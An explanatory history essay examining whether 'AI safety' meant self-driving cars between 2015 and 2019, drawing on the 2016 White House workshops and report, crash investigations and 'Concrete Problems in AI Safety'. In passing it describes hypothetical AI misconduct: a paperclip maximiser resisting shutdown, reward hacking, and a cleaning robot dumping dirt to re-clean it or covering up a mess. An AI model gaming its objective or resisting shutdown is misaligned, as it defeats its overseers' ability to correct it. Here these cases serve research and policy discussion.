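# Self-driving cars as the default meaning of "AI safety", 2015–2019

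## What "AI safety" could refer to in 2015

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, but the systems and harms people mean by it have changed over time. In the 2020s the phrase came to refer mostly to research on the most capable general-purpose models and the danger of losing control of them. Between 2015 and 2019 it often came up in discussions of self-driving cars, which official documents call autonomous or automated vehicles. In the same years a smaller research community used the phrase for the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. It is hard to establish how often listeners took "AI safety" to mean cars, partly because that community also had good reason to talk about cars.

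### The safety engineers

Safety engineering developed around machines that can kill people, such as aircraft, power plants, railways and vehicles, and its practitioners broadly agree on what safety is. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the field's dominant definition, in which a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely remove a risk altogether, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable. The answer differs between industries and depends on where and how people use the system.

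Industry standards turn this definition into a procedure. The best known is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) defines safety slightly more narrowly, as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, including harm to people that results from damage to property or the environment.

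The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which identifies what has to happen to prevent an injury. Here, lifting the cover by 5 millimetres must switch off the motor and stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliable that mechanism has to be, based on how bad an injury could be (a bruise, or an amputated hand) and how often workers lift the cover. Engineers use this assessment to assign the mechanism one of four "safety integrity levels", which is level 2 for the blade guard. They have to settle both requirements before they design the electronics.

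This system covered cars long before anyone tried to sell a driverless one. IEC listed anti-lock brakes and engine management among its examples, alongside railway signalling, aircraft flight controls and radiotherapy machines, and the car industry has its own version of the standard, ISO 26262. To a safety engineer, a self-driving car was a much harder case of a familiar job. In 2004 IEC had already conceded that nobody could in practice work out every failure mode of a complex electronic system or test all its possible behaviour. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples, makes that problem worse. Nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like, as an engineer can write down when a blade must stop, so specifying everything before the design begins becomes much less workable.

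### The researchers worried about superintelligence

The other community started from a thought experiment. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human ability far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea from there to the first organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. The institute later stopped trying to hasten such a system and focused on its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

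Early writing about superintelligence used terms other than "safety". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out design features for a mind that would be benevolent towards people, which it called "Friendly". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the phrase "control problem" for the question of how the people who build a superintelligence could control what it does. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading guide to the book, divides the problem into two parts. A project's sponsor has to make sure that the people it hires carry out its wishes, which is an old management problem. The project then has to make sure that the machine it builds carries out the project's wishes, which has no precedent in management.

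Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because being off would mean fewer paperclips. The two communities differ on what counts as a failure. In the blade example, harm follows when a mechanism does not do what its designers specified, whereas the paperclip machine causes harm by doing exactly what its designers specified. Its risk is also hard to assess, because there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate a likelihood, and the severity is human extinction.

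Not everyone thought the danger deserved this much attention. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that people can rationally proceed on the assumption that they will solve the control problem. It accepts that the threat is not zero, but holds that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. The disagreement is largely about how probable the disaster is, and neither side had data on that.

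In 2015 this community was tiny. GiveWell's overview for philanthropists, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, listed only a few relatively small non-profit and academic institutes, plus $10 million that Elon Musk had given to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, to pass on to researchers. By comparison, a single European research programme on automated driving, Prometheus, had cost €749 million between 1987 and 1995. Many of these AI safety researchers later preferred the word "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but it was not yet their usual term. Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as a later addition to the engineers' idea of safety, though which meaning of "AI safety" came first is disputed.

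### Why the car was the obvious example

In 2015, the self-driving car was a good example for explaining AI safety to a general audience because people could picture it, it ran on AI, and it could plainly kill somebody. Search engines and photo taggers posed no such obvious danger, and superintelligence did not exist. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks that took off in 2012, had sharply improved image recognition, which a car needs to recognise what its cameras see. Roads were also already dangerous, with about 40,000 deaths a year in the United States, so both the promise and the threat of self-driving cars were easy to grasp.

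In *Transportation (Annotated)*, a chapter of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected transport to be among the first areas in which the public would have to trust an AI system's safety in a critical task. They also expected cars to be most people's first encounter with a physical AI system, and so to shape opinion of AI in general. The study's overview called transport a "prime example" of a field that had adopted AI with astonishing speed, but noted that none of the approaches AI100 had considered amounted to a general-purpose AI. The forecast that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace" was too optimistic, but it shows what well-informed people expected in 2016.

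They had some grounds for it:

- **2004–2007.** DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. No team finished the 150-mile desert course in March 2004, five vehicles finished in October 2005, and in November 2007 the contest moved to an urban setting.
- **2009.** Google began developing self-driving cars, without announcing it.
- **2011–2012.** Nevada passed a law on autonomous cars in June 2011, and the next year licensed a Toyota Prius carrying Google's technology, the first such licence in the United States.
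- **April 2015.** A car from the parts maker Delphi crossed the United States with software driving for 99% of the distance.
- **July 2015.** Google announced that its test cars had been in 14 minor accidents over nearly 2 million miles, and blamed human drivers for all of them.
- **October 2015.** Tesla released Autopilot, which steers within a lane and adjusts speed, to its customers in the United States.
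- **7 May 2016.** Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, hit a lorry that was turning across the highway.
- **2016–2017.** BMW, with Intel and the camera company Mobileye, promised a "highly and fully automated" car by 2021, and Ford promised one without a steering wheel by the same year. Neither met the date.
- **18 March 2018.** An Uber test car under software control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

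In 2015 the hazard from self-driving cars was still mostly hypothetical, and the deaths came later. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, called Brown's death the first fatal crash of an autonomous car in the United States, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, classed the car differently. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, which means that it assists a driver who has to keep watching the road. NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which came from relying too heavily on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

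Herzberg's death did involve a system built to drive by itself, with an employee behind the wheel as a backup. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported the early findings two months later: the software had taken her first for an unknown object, then for a vehicle, then for a bicycle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final account, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had also designed it to leave hard emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at her phone.

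The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but mostly criticized Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It also lacked proper procedures for assessing risk and an adequate way of keeping operators alert. The NTSB traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture" and told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. An investigator would use the same terms for an airline or a chemical plant. "AI" does not appear in the list of abbreviations at the start of either crash report. The crashes are good evidence that the public was worried about self-driving cars, but much weaker evidence that people called that worry "AI safety".

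### Example, template and default meaning

The idea that "AI safety" used to mean self-driving cars combines three separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that cars were the usual example of AI safety. Counting the examples in reports, talks and articles would be enough to show this, if cars came well ahead of medical devices, household robots and weapons. But the choice of example doesn't settle what the term meant. Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* has a passage headed "Why research AI safety?" that begins with the need for an AI system to do what its owner wants when it controls a car, an aircraft or a pacemaker, then turns to superintelligence in the next paragraph. Further down, a passenger asks an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters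 and covered in vomit". This story illustrates the paperclip problem, in which a machine follows an instruction too literally without malfunctioning. A count of examples would treat both passages as the same kind of evidence, though the airport story illustrates a concern of superintelligence researchers.

A stronger claim is that cars were the *template*, meaning that people took their methods and rules for AI from the regulation and engineering of vehicles. Evidence for this would include a government extending road-vehicle rules to other AI systems, or researchers adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning. But car makers share most of their methods with aviation, railways and process plants, so if a document on AI recommends hazard analysis or independent accident investigation, the source may be safety engineering in general. A document can also use cars as an example without using them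 as a template. The White House's 2016 report on AI, for instance, uses cars as its regulatory example but explains AI safety with a cleaning robot.

Calling cars the default meaning of "AI safety" is a claim that listeners assumed the term referred to cars unless the speaker said otherwise. If researchers on superintelligence regularly had to say "AGI safety" (AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task) or "long-term AI safety" for a mixed audience to follow them, while people working on cars could use the bare term, that would suggest cars were the default. A recorded misunderstanding, in which a listener assumed the speaker meant cars and the speaker corrected them, would be stronger evidence. Any unqualified use of the term for superintelligence that a general audience readily understood would count against the claim.

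A qualifier like "long-term" needs careful reading, because it might distinguish superintelligence from autonomous weapons or automated trading as easily as from cars. In a small example from 2015, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in January on research priorities for AI, and by October it was answering the question of which AI systems the letter was about. Its *AI FAQ* (2015) begins the answer by acknowledging that meanings of "artificial intelligence" had proliferated. Readers evidently could not tell from that term which systems were at issue, but nothing in the exchange suggests that they had been thinking of cars in particular.

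Default meanings also vary with the audience. In 2017, transport ministry officials and machine learning researchers could each have had a settled but different understanding of "AI safety", so usage in one group is poor evidence of usage in the other.

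## The White House workshops and report of 2016

Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, held five public workshops on AI with universities and other partners. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and the office received 161 written comments after asking for them. In October the administration published its conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials, car engineers and researchers worried about superintelligence all contributed, so the record is useful for comparing what each group meant by safety.

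Press coverage of the first workshop, on law and governance, already featured a self-driving car. *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*, an extract posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, uses an autonomous car avoiding a collision as its example of an AI system making an immediate decision. In it, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, argued that design requirements at such an early stage could get in the way of safer machines, so he thought it was up to the makers to persuade the public that their vehicles were safe. The government's position in October was similar.

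### The Carnegie Mellon workshop

The workshop on safety and control took place on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which also ran a technical day on 27 June. The announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), begins with the view, common among technical leaders, that the main limit on using AI was people's confidence in its safety. To explain why that confidence is hard to earn, the organisers asked readers to imagine an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. They added two complications that apply well beyond cars: some systems change their behaviour as they learn, and some have to deal with other learning systems built by somebody else.

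*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016), by the university's press officer, described a slightly different problem in the same construction zone, where the vehicle needs to get a human driver's attention and hand over control. It called this a "soon-to-be-familiar example". The example was well chosen, since Joshua Brown had died in his Tesla seven weeks earlier, and the NTSB later found that inattentive people behind the wheel had contributed to both his death and Elaine Herzberg's.

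The organisers wanted AI researchers to meet the "assurance community", the people whose job is to check that critical systems are safe. The invitation reached some of them on 17 June, when Petras (2016) forwarded it to a mailing list for system-safety engineers in a message titled *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) gives the programme for both days. Seventeen people spoke in the four panels of the public day, mostly from universities and federal agencies, with one each from Microsoft and Google. The last panel, on systems and safety engineering, included Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, spoke only on the technical day. The public day therefore had three speakers from companies with a stake in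 automated driving (Uber, ZF and Google), and none from an organisation concerned mainly with existential risk.

Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon, on the same panel as Bagnell and Murray, used a car to show where older engineering methods have difficulty. One of his slides gave the requirement that the car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, with brackets around "stop", "pedestrians" and "in a crosswalk", apparently to mark the terms an engineer would have to define precisely. Another gave the definition of validation from DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, under which engineers must establish that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. A third set out the form of an argument in which somebody observes some data, accepts a reason for trusting what the data indicate, and concludes that a pedestrian is present. When a system has learned from photographs, that reason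 is inside the trained model, where an engineer cannot easily check it.

### What the speakers argued

The fullest account of the talks is a set of notes by an attendee who was worried about superintelligence. The attendee picked out points relevant to the control problem, wrote little about the more mundane talks, and warned readers that superintelligence would therefore look like a more frequent topic than it was. According to the notes, most talks dealt with verification and reliability in present-day systems, especially safety-critical ones. Automated vehicles and AI in health care were common topics, and cars may well have taken up more of the two days than the notes reflect. From the talks, the audience's reactions and conversations with about a dozen people, the attendee concluded, with disappointment, that most participants did not regard long-term risk as a serious issue.

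Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that one accident might halt research and make the public overlook hundreds of lives saved. He put the time frame for these issues at 12 to 24 months, and Herzberg died just under 21 months later. Moore also thought AI systems would be hard to verify because the number of possible behaviours grows explosively. He discussed two remedies, testing on random cases and mathematical proof, which often turns up unsafe cases nobody had thought of.

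His example of an ethical problem was a car that must decide whether to hit a deer to slightly improve its driver's chance of survival. Programmers would need to give the car a fixed number for how many deer a human is worth. He compared this with civil engineering, where designers already assume a sum they will spend to save a life. In the discussion afterwards, he said he wanted to keep unintended failures separate from superintelligence scenarios.

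Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was more willing to bring the two together. He recommended running several models of a situation side by side, because a danger missing from one may appear in another. He then amused the audience by calling superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and pointing out that some people had come because of it. He said that scientists would have to engage with both public fears and the experts who shared them, but did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

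Mallah spoke on what he called "Medium Term AI Safety". He argued that the quantities a machine learns to optimize do not correspond neatly to what people care about, so a system whose values differ from ours on just one dimension could still do great harm. He also brought up subgoals that an advanced system might adopt because they help with almost any final goal. The audience listened politely, and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed.

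Amodei worked on many of the same failures but drew a different practical conclusion. He thought that the public paid too much attention to artificial general intelligence, and he described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best approach was to work on the safety of current systems. An engineer from Uber could accept that programme without taking a position on superintelligence, which may be why it gained more acceptance in Washington than Mallah's did.

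Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted people to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council warned that the public could turn against AI as it had against genetically modified crops in Europe, where a few health scares had outweighed large benefits in people's minds. The attendee concluded that much of the interest in safety came from this fear that an accident would frighten the public and that frightened politicians would cut research funding. That would help explain the prominence of cars, which were much more likely than a superintelligence to be involved in a fatal accident in the next two years.

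### Cars and drones as the regulatory case

In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council began its discussion of regulation with products the law already covered, using cars and aircraft as examples. It said regulators should weigh the risks AI removes from a product as well as those it adds, and should first ask whether existing rules are adequate. Most people who commented to OSTP opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice. They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, and some suggested that the system for regulating motor vehicles could accommodate self-driving vehicles without a new structure.

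The chapter's case study covers self-driving cars and drones together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates the cars, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the drones, and both agencies belong to the Department of Transportation. For cars, the council gave a baseline of roughly one death per 100 million miles of human driving and called matching it "a formidable challenge".

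The first difficulty is that nobody has a concise description of driving. Obeying every traffic law isn't enough, since a good driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident or pass a double-parked car. Such situations are rare, but so are traffic deaths, and a car that mishandles even a small share of these situations will do worse than a human driver. A machine learning system is most reliable in cases that resemble its training data, so its developers have to find enough examples of rare events.

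The council used aviation as its model for sharing safety data. Airlines share data on incidents across the industry. Car makers had no comparable system. Only fatal accidents were reported consistently, and states and localities chose what else to collect. Without data on near misses, a company has to drive many more test miles to establish that its car is safe. The council therefore recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers on sharing data.

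The government allowed limited use of drones and self-driving cars at first and aimed to relax the limits as evidence accumulated. An FAA rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, up to 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The FAA planned to loosen these limits once experience showed how to do so safely. For cars, the Department of Transportation issued its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on 20 September. The policy gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment as guidance, offered the states a model policy, and explored what regulators could do with their existing powers, including granting exemptions for unconventional designs.

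Cars and drones were the leading examples in the government's thinking about regulation. When the council defined autonomy, it remarked that "much of the literature" focused on cars and aircraft, and added that the concept also covers automated financial trading and software that selects what people see online. The remark is direct evidence from 2016 that cars were a standard example, though of autonomy rather than AI safety.

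### A robot for AI safety itself

The council's explanation of AI safety comes ten pages after the case study and does not mention self-driving cars. Experts at the workshops had told officials that concern about safety and control was one of the main obstacles to using AI. The council agreed that nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it creates no unacceptable risk of serious harm. It described the central difficulty as moving from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where systems meet things their designers did not anticipate.

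The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper of which Amodei was first author, though a self-driving car in a construction zone would also have illustrated this well. The paper's five research problems all involve a robot that cleans a house or an office. For example, the robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner. The council used the robot to show how a machine could be better than any human at finding dirt and still fail to keep a wet mop away from an electrical socket.

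Moore had suggested listing possible bad outcomes and writing specialised tests for each. To show what can happen without such tests, the council again used an example unrelated to cars, a photo-captioning program that was accurate on most photographs but labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas.

Some of the comments to OSTP followed the same pattern. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints a selection. Alex Kozak wrote on behalf of X, the Google laboratory that had been developing the company's self-driving cars, and endorsed the five problems as the right ones for anybody building safer products. His example in the reprinted passage was a cleaning robot covering up a mess. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which was worried about extinction, proposed four research topics for long-term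 safety. Two of them, scalable oversight (keeping a system on track when people can check its work only occasionally) and reward hacking (a system finding an unintended shortcut to a high score), are also among the paper's five. Neither X nor the institute used a car to explain the research in the reprinted passages.

The discussion ends with a section headed "AI Safety Engineering". Speakers at the Carnegie Mellon workshop had wanted to connect AI with the older field of safety engineering. The council wrote that AI developers could learn from that field how to check a system against its requirements, manage risk and explain it to the people affected, and build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This experience came from "aircraft, power plants, bridges, and vehicles". The council thought that AI was still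 partly a craft that relied on intuition and experiment, and that other engineering fields had become more predictable as they acquired theory and professional training. In Recommendation 19, it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, had asked in its comment for the creation of a discipline called AI safety engineering. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also wrote about catastrophic risks from general AI, had already used the name in the title of a 2013 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". The association argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. This is plausible for a car or a drone, but the two communities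 disagreed about whether it is true of a machine that resists attempts to switch it off.

### Why superintelligence was to change little

The National Science and Technology Council addressed that disagreement. It described the intelligence explosion and acknowledged that in the worst version humans could become extinct. It also agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote in their covering letter that broadly human-level machines were very unlikely within 20 years.

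The policy argument did not depend much on that forecast. The council said long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears are justified. If so, officials do not need to decide how probable a catastrophe is. The council held that the best way to prepare for a speculative long-term risk is to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

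The council gave no real argument for the premise, which is open to doubt. Amodei's talk supports it, since he thought extreme accidents were larger versions of ordinary ones. Andrew Critch of MIRI had given OSTP a reason to reject it. He wrote that machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should develop a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted theory that would let people reason about such a machine before they switched it on, even for a test, and researchers who would look for ways around their own safeguards, as computer security teams do.

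Moore's list of bad outcomes can work for a car, because engineers can test the car on a closed track and the worst failure kills a few people. The method is much weaker for a system that might devise an outcome missing from the list. If Critch was right, the two views would have led the government to fund different research even in 2016, though perhaps not to set different rules for products already on sale. The council's position is stronger on regulation than on research, and the council partly conceded this by setting aside some money for long-term questions.

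MIRI still called the result "very promising", because the government had acknowledged the debate and recommended some research on the subject. Its post quoted the passages on general AI and on milestones that might signal its approach, and noted the discussion of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The post did not mention the report's case study on cars and drones, or cars at all.

An interview that President Obama gave to *Wired* that October produced a similar split. MIRI picked out his remarks on superintelligence. Obama had said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but that it was prudent to watch for signs of its arrival. *Yikes*, a blog post by a regular speaker on self-driving cars, focused on his remarks about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. *Yikes* called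 this "the #1 question in the mind of the public" and said it came up at almost every talk the speaker gave. It argued that such cases were so rare that companies should ignore them until self-driving cars were already saving lives. Cars were clearly prominent in public discussion of AI, but much of that discussion was about this moral puzzle, which *Yikes* treated as a distraction from safety.

### The research plan and its 2019 update

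The companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federal research. Its fourth strategy was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing, gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- Developers cannot test every state of a complex environment.
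- Systems that go on learning after deployment may behave unpredictably.
- The goals that programmers write down may not match the goals they intended.
- People vary in how they respond to a machine, and this affects its safety.

All four apply to self-driving cars, which the strategy never mentions. Its examples include doctors who need reasons for a diagnosis, a NASA system that monitors spacecraft for faults, and disguises that fool facial recognition. It mentions vehicles once, citing their manual controls as an example of something people trust because they can see how it works.

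The strategy ends with a passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" that reads like MIRI's work. It discusses systems that rewrite their own software and calls for research on four safeguards: systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals, ways to confine systems during evaluation, ways for systems to infer what their users value, and ways to prove that those values would survive a system's changes to itself. The strategy's references on AI safety include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. Federal research planners therefore knew of the superintelligence researchers' agenda in October 2016 and were prepared to include it under safety, though with the label "long-term".

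Cars entered the strategy in 2019 with NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, an update that followed President Trump's executive order on AI that February. The update kept the 2016 text, including the long-term passage, and put new material in front of it. A box listed what agencies had done for AI safety and security since 2016. The first item was the Department of Transportation's October 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, along with a note that 14 companies had published voluntary assessments of their cars' safety. The other items were three military and intelligence research programmes on attacks against AI systems, and the Defense Department's commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

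The presence of the cars in this list matters more than their position, since the box on shared datasets also opens with a Department of Transportation project. Automated vehicles were one of the few civilian programmes that officials could cite as something the government had done about AI safety, rather than something researchers ought to study. The new text also repeated the advice to borrow from safety engineering but added, as Recommendation 19 had not, that AI had problems of its own, such as inputs designed to fool a model or corrupted training data, which would need new techniques.

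### How far the case supports the car meaning

The evidence best supports the claim that self-driving cars were the usual example. They serve as examples in the Carnegie Mellon announcement and press release, share the regulatory case study with drones, and appear among the government's safety programmes by 2019. But this support mainly concerns the regulation of AI products, where cars were the first example that came to mind. When the White House discussed AI safety as a research problem, it used the example of a cleaning robot, taken from a machine learning paper.

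Cars were only a partial template. The policy of adapting existing rules and loosening them as evidence accumulates came from the Department of Transportation, but it applied to drones as much as to cars. The engineering methods came from safety engineering in general. When the council directly compared car makers with airlines, it wanted the car makers to behave more like the airlines.

There is little sign that cars were the default meaning of "AI safety". The council's summary introduces the term in a paragraph about AI that controls physical equipment, and discusses decisions about people, such as bail and sentencing, under fairness. An official who learned the term there would have thought of physical machines, including robots and drones as well as cars.

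The attendee at Carnegie Mellon complained that the publicity had not specified whether the workshop would deal with long-term or short-term safety, and was surprised to find almost nobody who took long-term safety seriously. This is the closest thing in this episode to a recorded misunderstanding. The organisers had used "safety" without a qualifier to mean the safety of systems in use or close to it, whereas Mallah said "medium term" and the federal planners wrote "long-term". This suggests that the unqualified term tended to mean near-term safety at government events, but not that anybody heard it as "cars", since the attendee was confused about the time horizon.

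Even then, superintelligence researchers used "AI safety" without a qualifier among themselves. The council's footnotes cite a Future of Life Institute page from October 2015, titled "AI Safety Conference in Puerto Rico", about a meeting on the future of AI.

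## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its cleaning robot

The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 brought together researchers who built AI systems and people who worried about superintelligence. Its organisers wrote an open letter that both groups could sign, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI. The letter does not use the word "safety", and it mentions autonomous vehicles once, in a list of tasks at which AI had recently succeeded.

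Some of the letter's supporters did use the word. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described the signatories as AI scientists and "AI safety researchers". The three safety researchers it named were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI. CSER's readers expected to hear about human extinction, so the notice is weak evidence of how a general audience understood the term. But it shows that one group was already using "AI safety" on its own to mean research on superintelligence, nine months before Tesla released Autopilot.

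### Cars as a short-term problem

The research agenda that accompanied the letter had more to do with cars. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided their topics into short-term and long-term priorities, and raised every problem about self-driving cars under the short term. These passages date from the start, since they already appear in a draft of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). They cover five topics:

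- If self-driving cars halved annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits, so lawyers needed to find a framework in which the benefits could survive.
- Somebody would have to decide how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring a person against near-certain and expensive damage to property.
- Engineers would want mathematical proof that a safety-critical system such as a car behaves as specified.
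- Ethicists and computer scientists would probably have to work together on simplified rules for a car's decisions in critical situations, since a better rule is no use if the car cannot apply it in time.
- Cars would be a good place to study how software and people hand control to each other.

The long-term half of the agenda reuses the headings for computer science research (verification, validity, security and control) but with different examples, such as programs that rewrite themselves, "containers" for systems that might do harm outside them, and machines that resist being switched off. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of very capable AI arriving was enough to justify a modest investment in such research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

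The agenda also has an early cleaning robot. Under "validity", Russell and colleagues explained how a system can pass a mathematical proof and still do harm. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", so the system can fail because φ is false or because ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a car might provably stop for anyone on a marked crossing, provided that its cameras can see 50 metres ahead. Fog would make φ false, and ψ does not cover people who cross elsewhere.

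To illustrate a bad requirement, they used a robot vacuum cleaner from the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. The robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Its designers should have told it to keep the floor clean.

### What counted as an accident

In June 2016, a week before his talk at Carnegie Mellon, Amodei and five researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which the White House would quote in October. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had signed the open letter. The paper defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system in real use. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for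 it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect.

This definition covers harm of any size and systems of any ability. It applies both to a car that hits somebody because its developers chose its training data badly and to the paperclip machine. A car engineer and a superintelligence researcher could therefore both accept it, although they disagreed about which accidents were likely.

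Amodei and colleagues remarked in passing that public discussions often referred to the reduction of accident risk as "AI safety". They wrote that much of the public discussion of accidents had highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective, which they thought unnecessary and likely to encourage speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, likewise called most earlier discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative". This would have been an odd complaint if most people had understood AI safety to mean self-driving cars, which were already on the road. Both remarks come from researchers who wanted to set their work apart from the speculation, and they may have overestimated how much of it the public had heard.

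Amodei described his thinking in a podcast that August, published as Conn's *Transcript* (2016). He said machine learning researchers had studied particular failures, but in scattered papers that were often about one application. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines smarter than people, and he found their work thought-provoking but too far from the systems he could test. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between the two. As he had at Carnegie Mellon, he treated Bostrom's scenarios as larger versions of the problems he could study now. When he explained how he differed from people who concentrated on the long term, he called them "the AI safety community", with no qualifier.

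The compromise worked for both Etzioni, who told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions", and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned about advanced AI. In a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know whether the risks from advanced AI were tractable, and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. Two days after Google's announcement, Petras (2016), in *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, forwarded news of the paper to the safety engineers' mailing list that had received the Carnegie Mellon invitation.

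### Five problems, restated for a car

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problems in their paper with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The phrase "cleaning robot" occurs about 15 times. "Autonomous vehicles" occurs once, in the first sentence of the introduction, which lists them as an area of rapid progress alongside computer vision, video games and the board game Go. The body of the paper never uses the words "car" or "self-driving", though it mentions robot helicopters, power grids, speech recognition and advertising.

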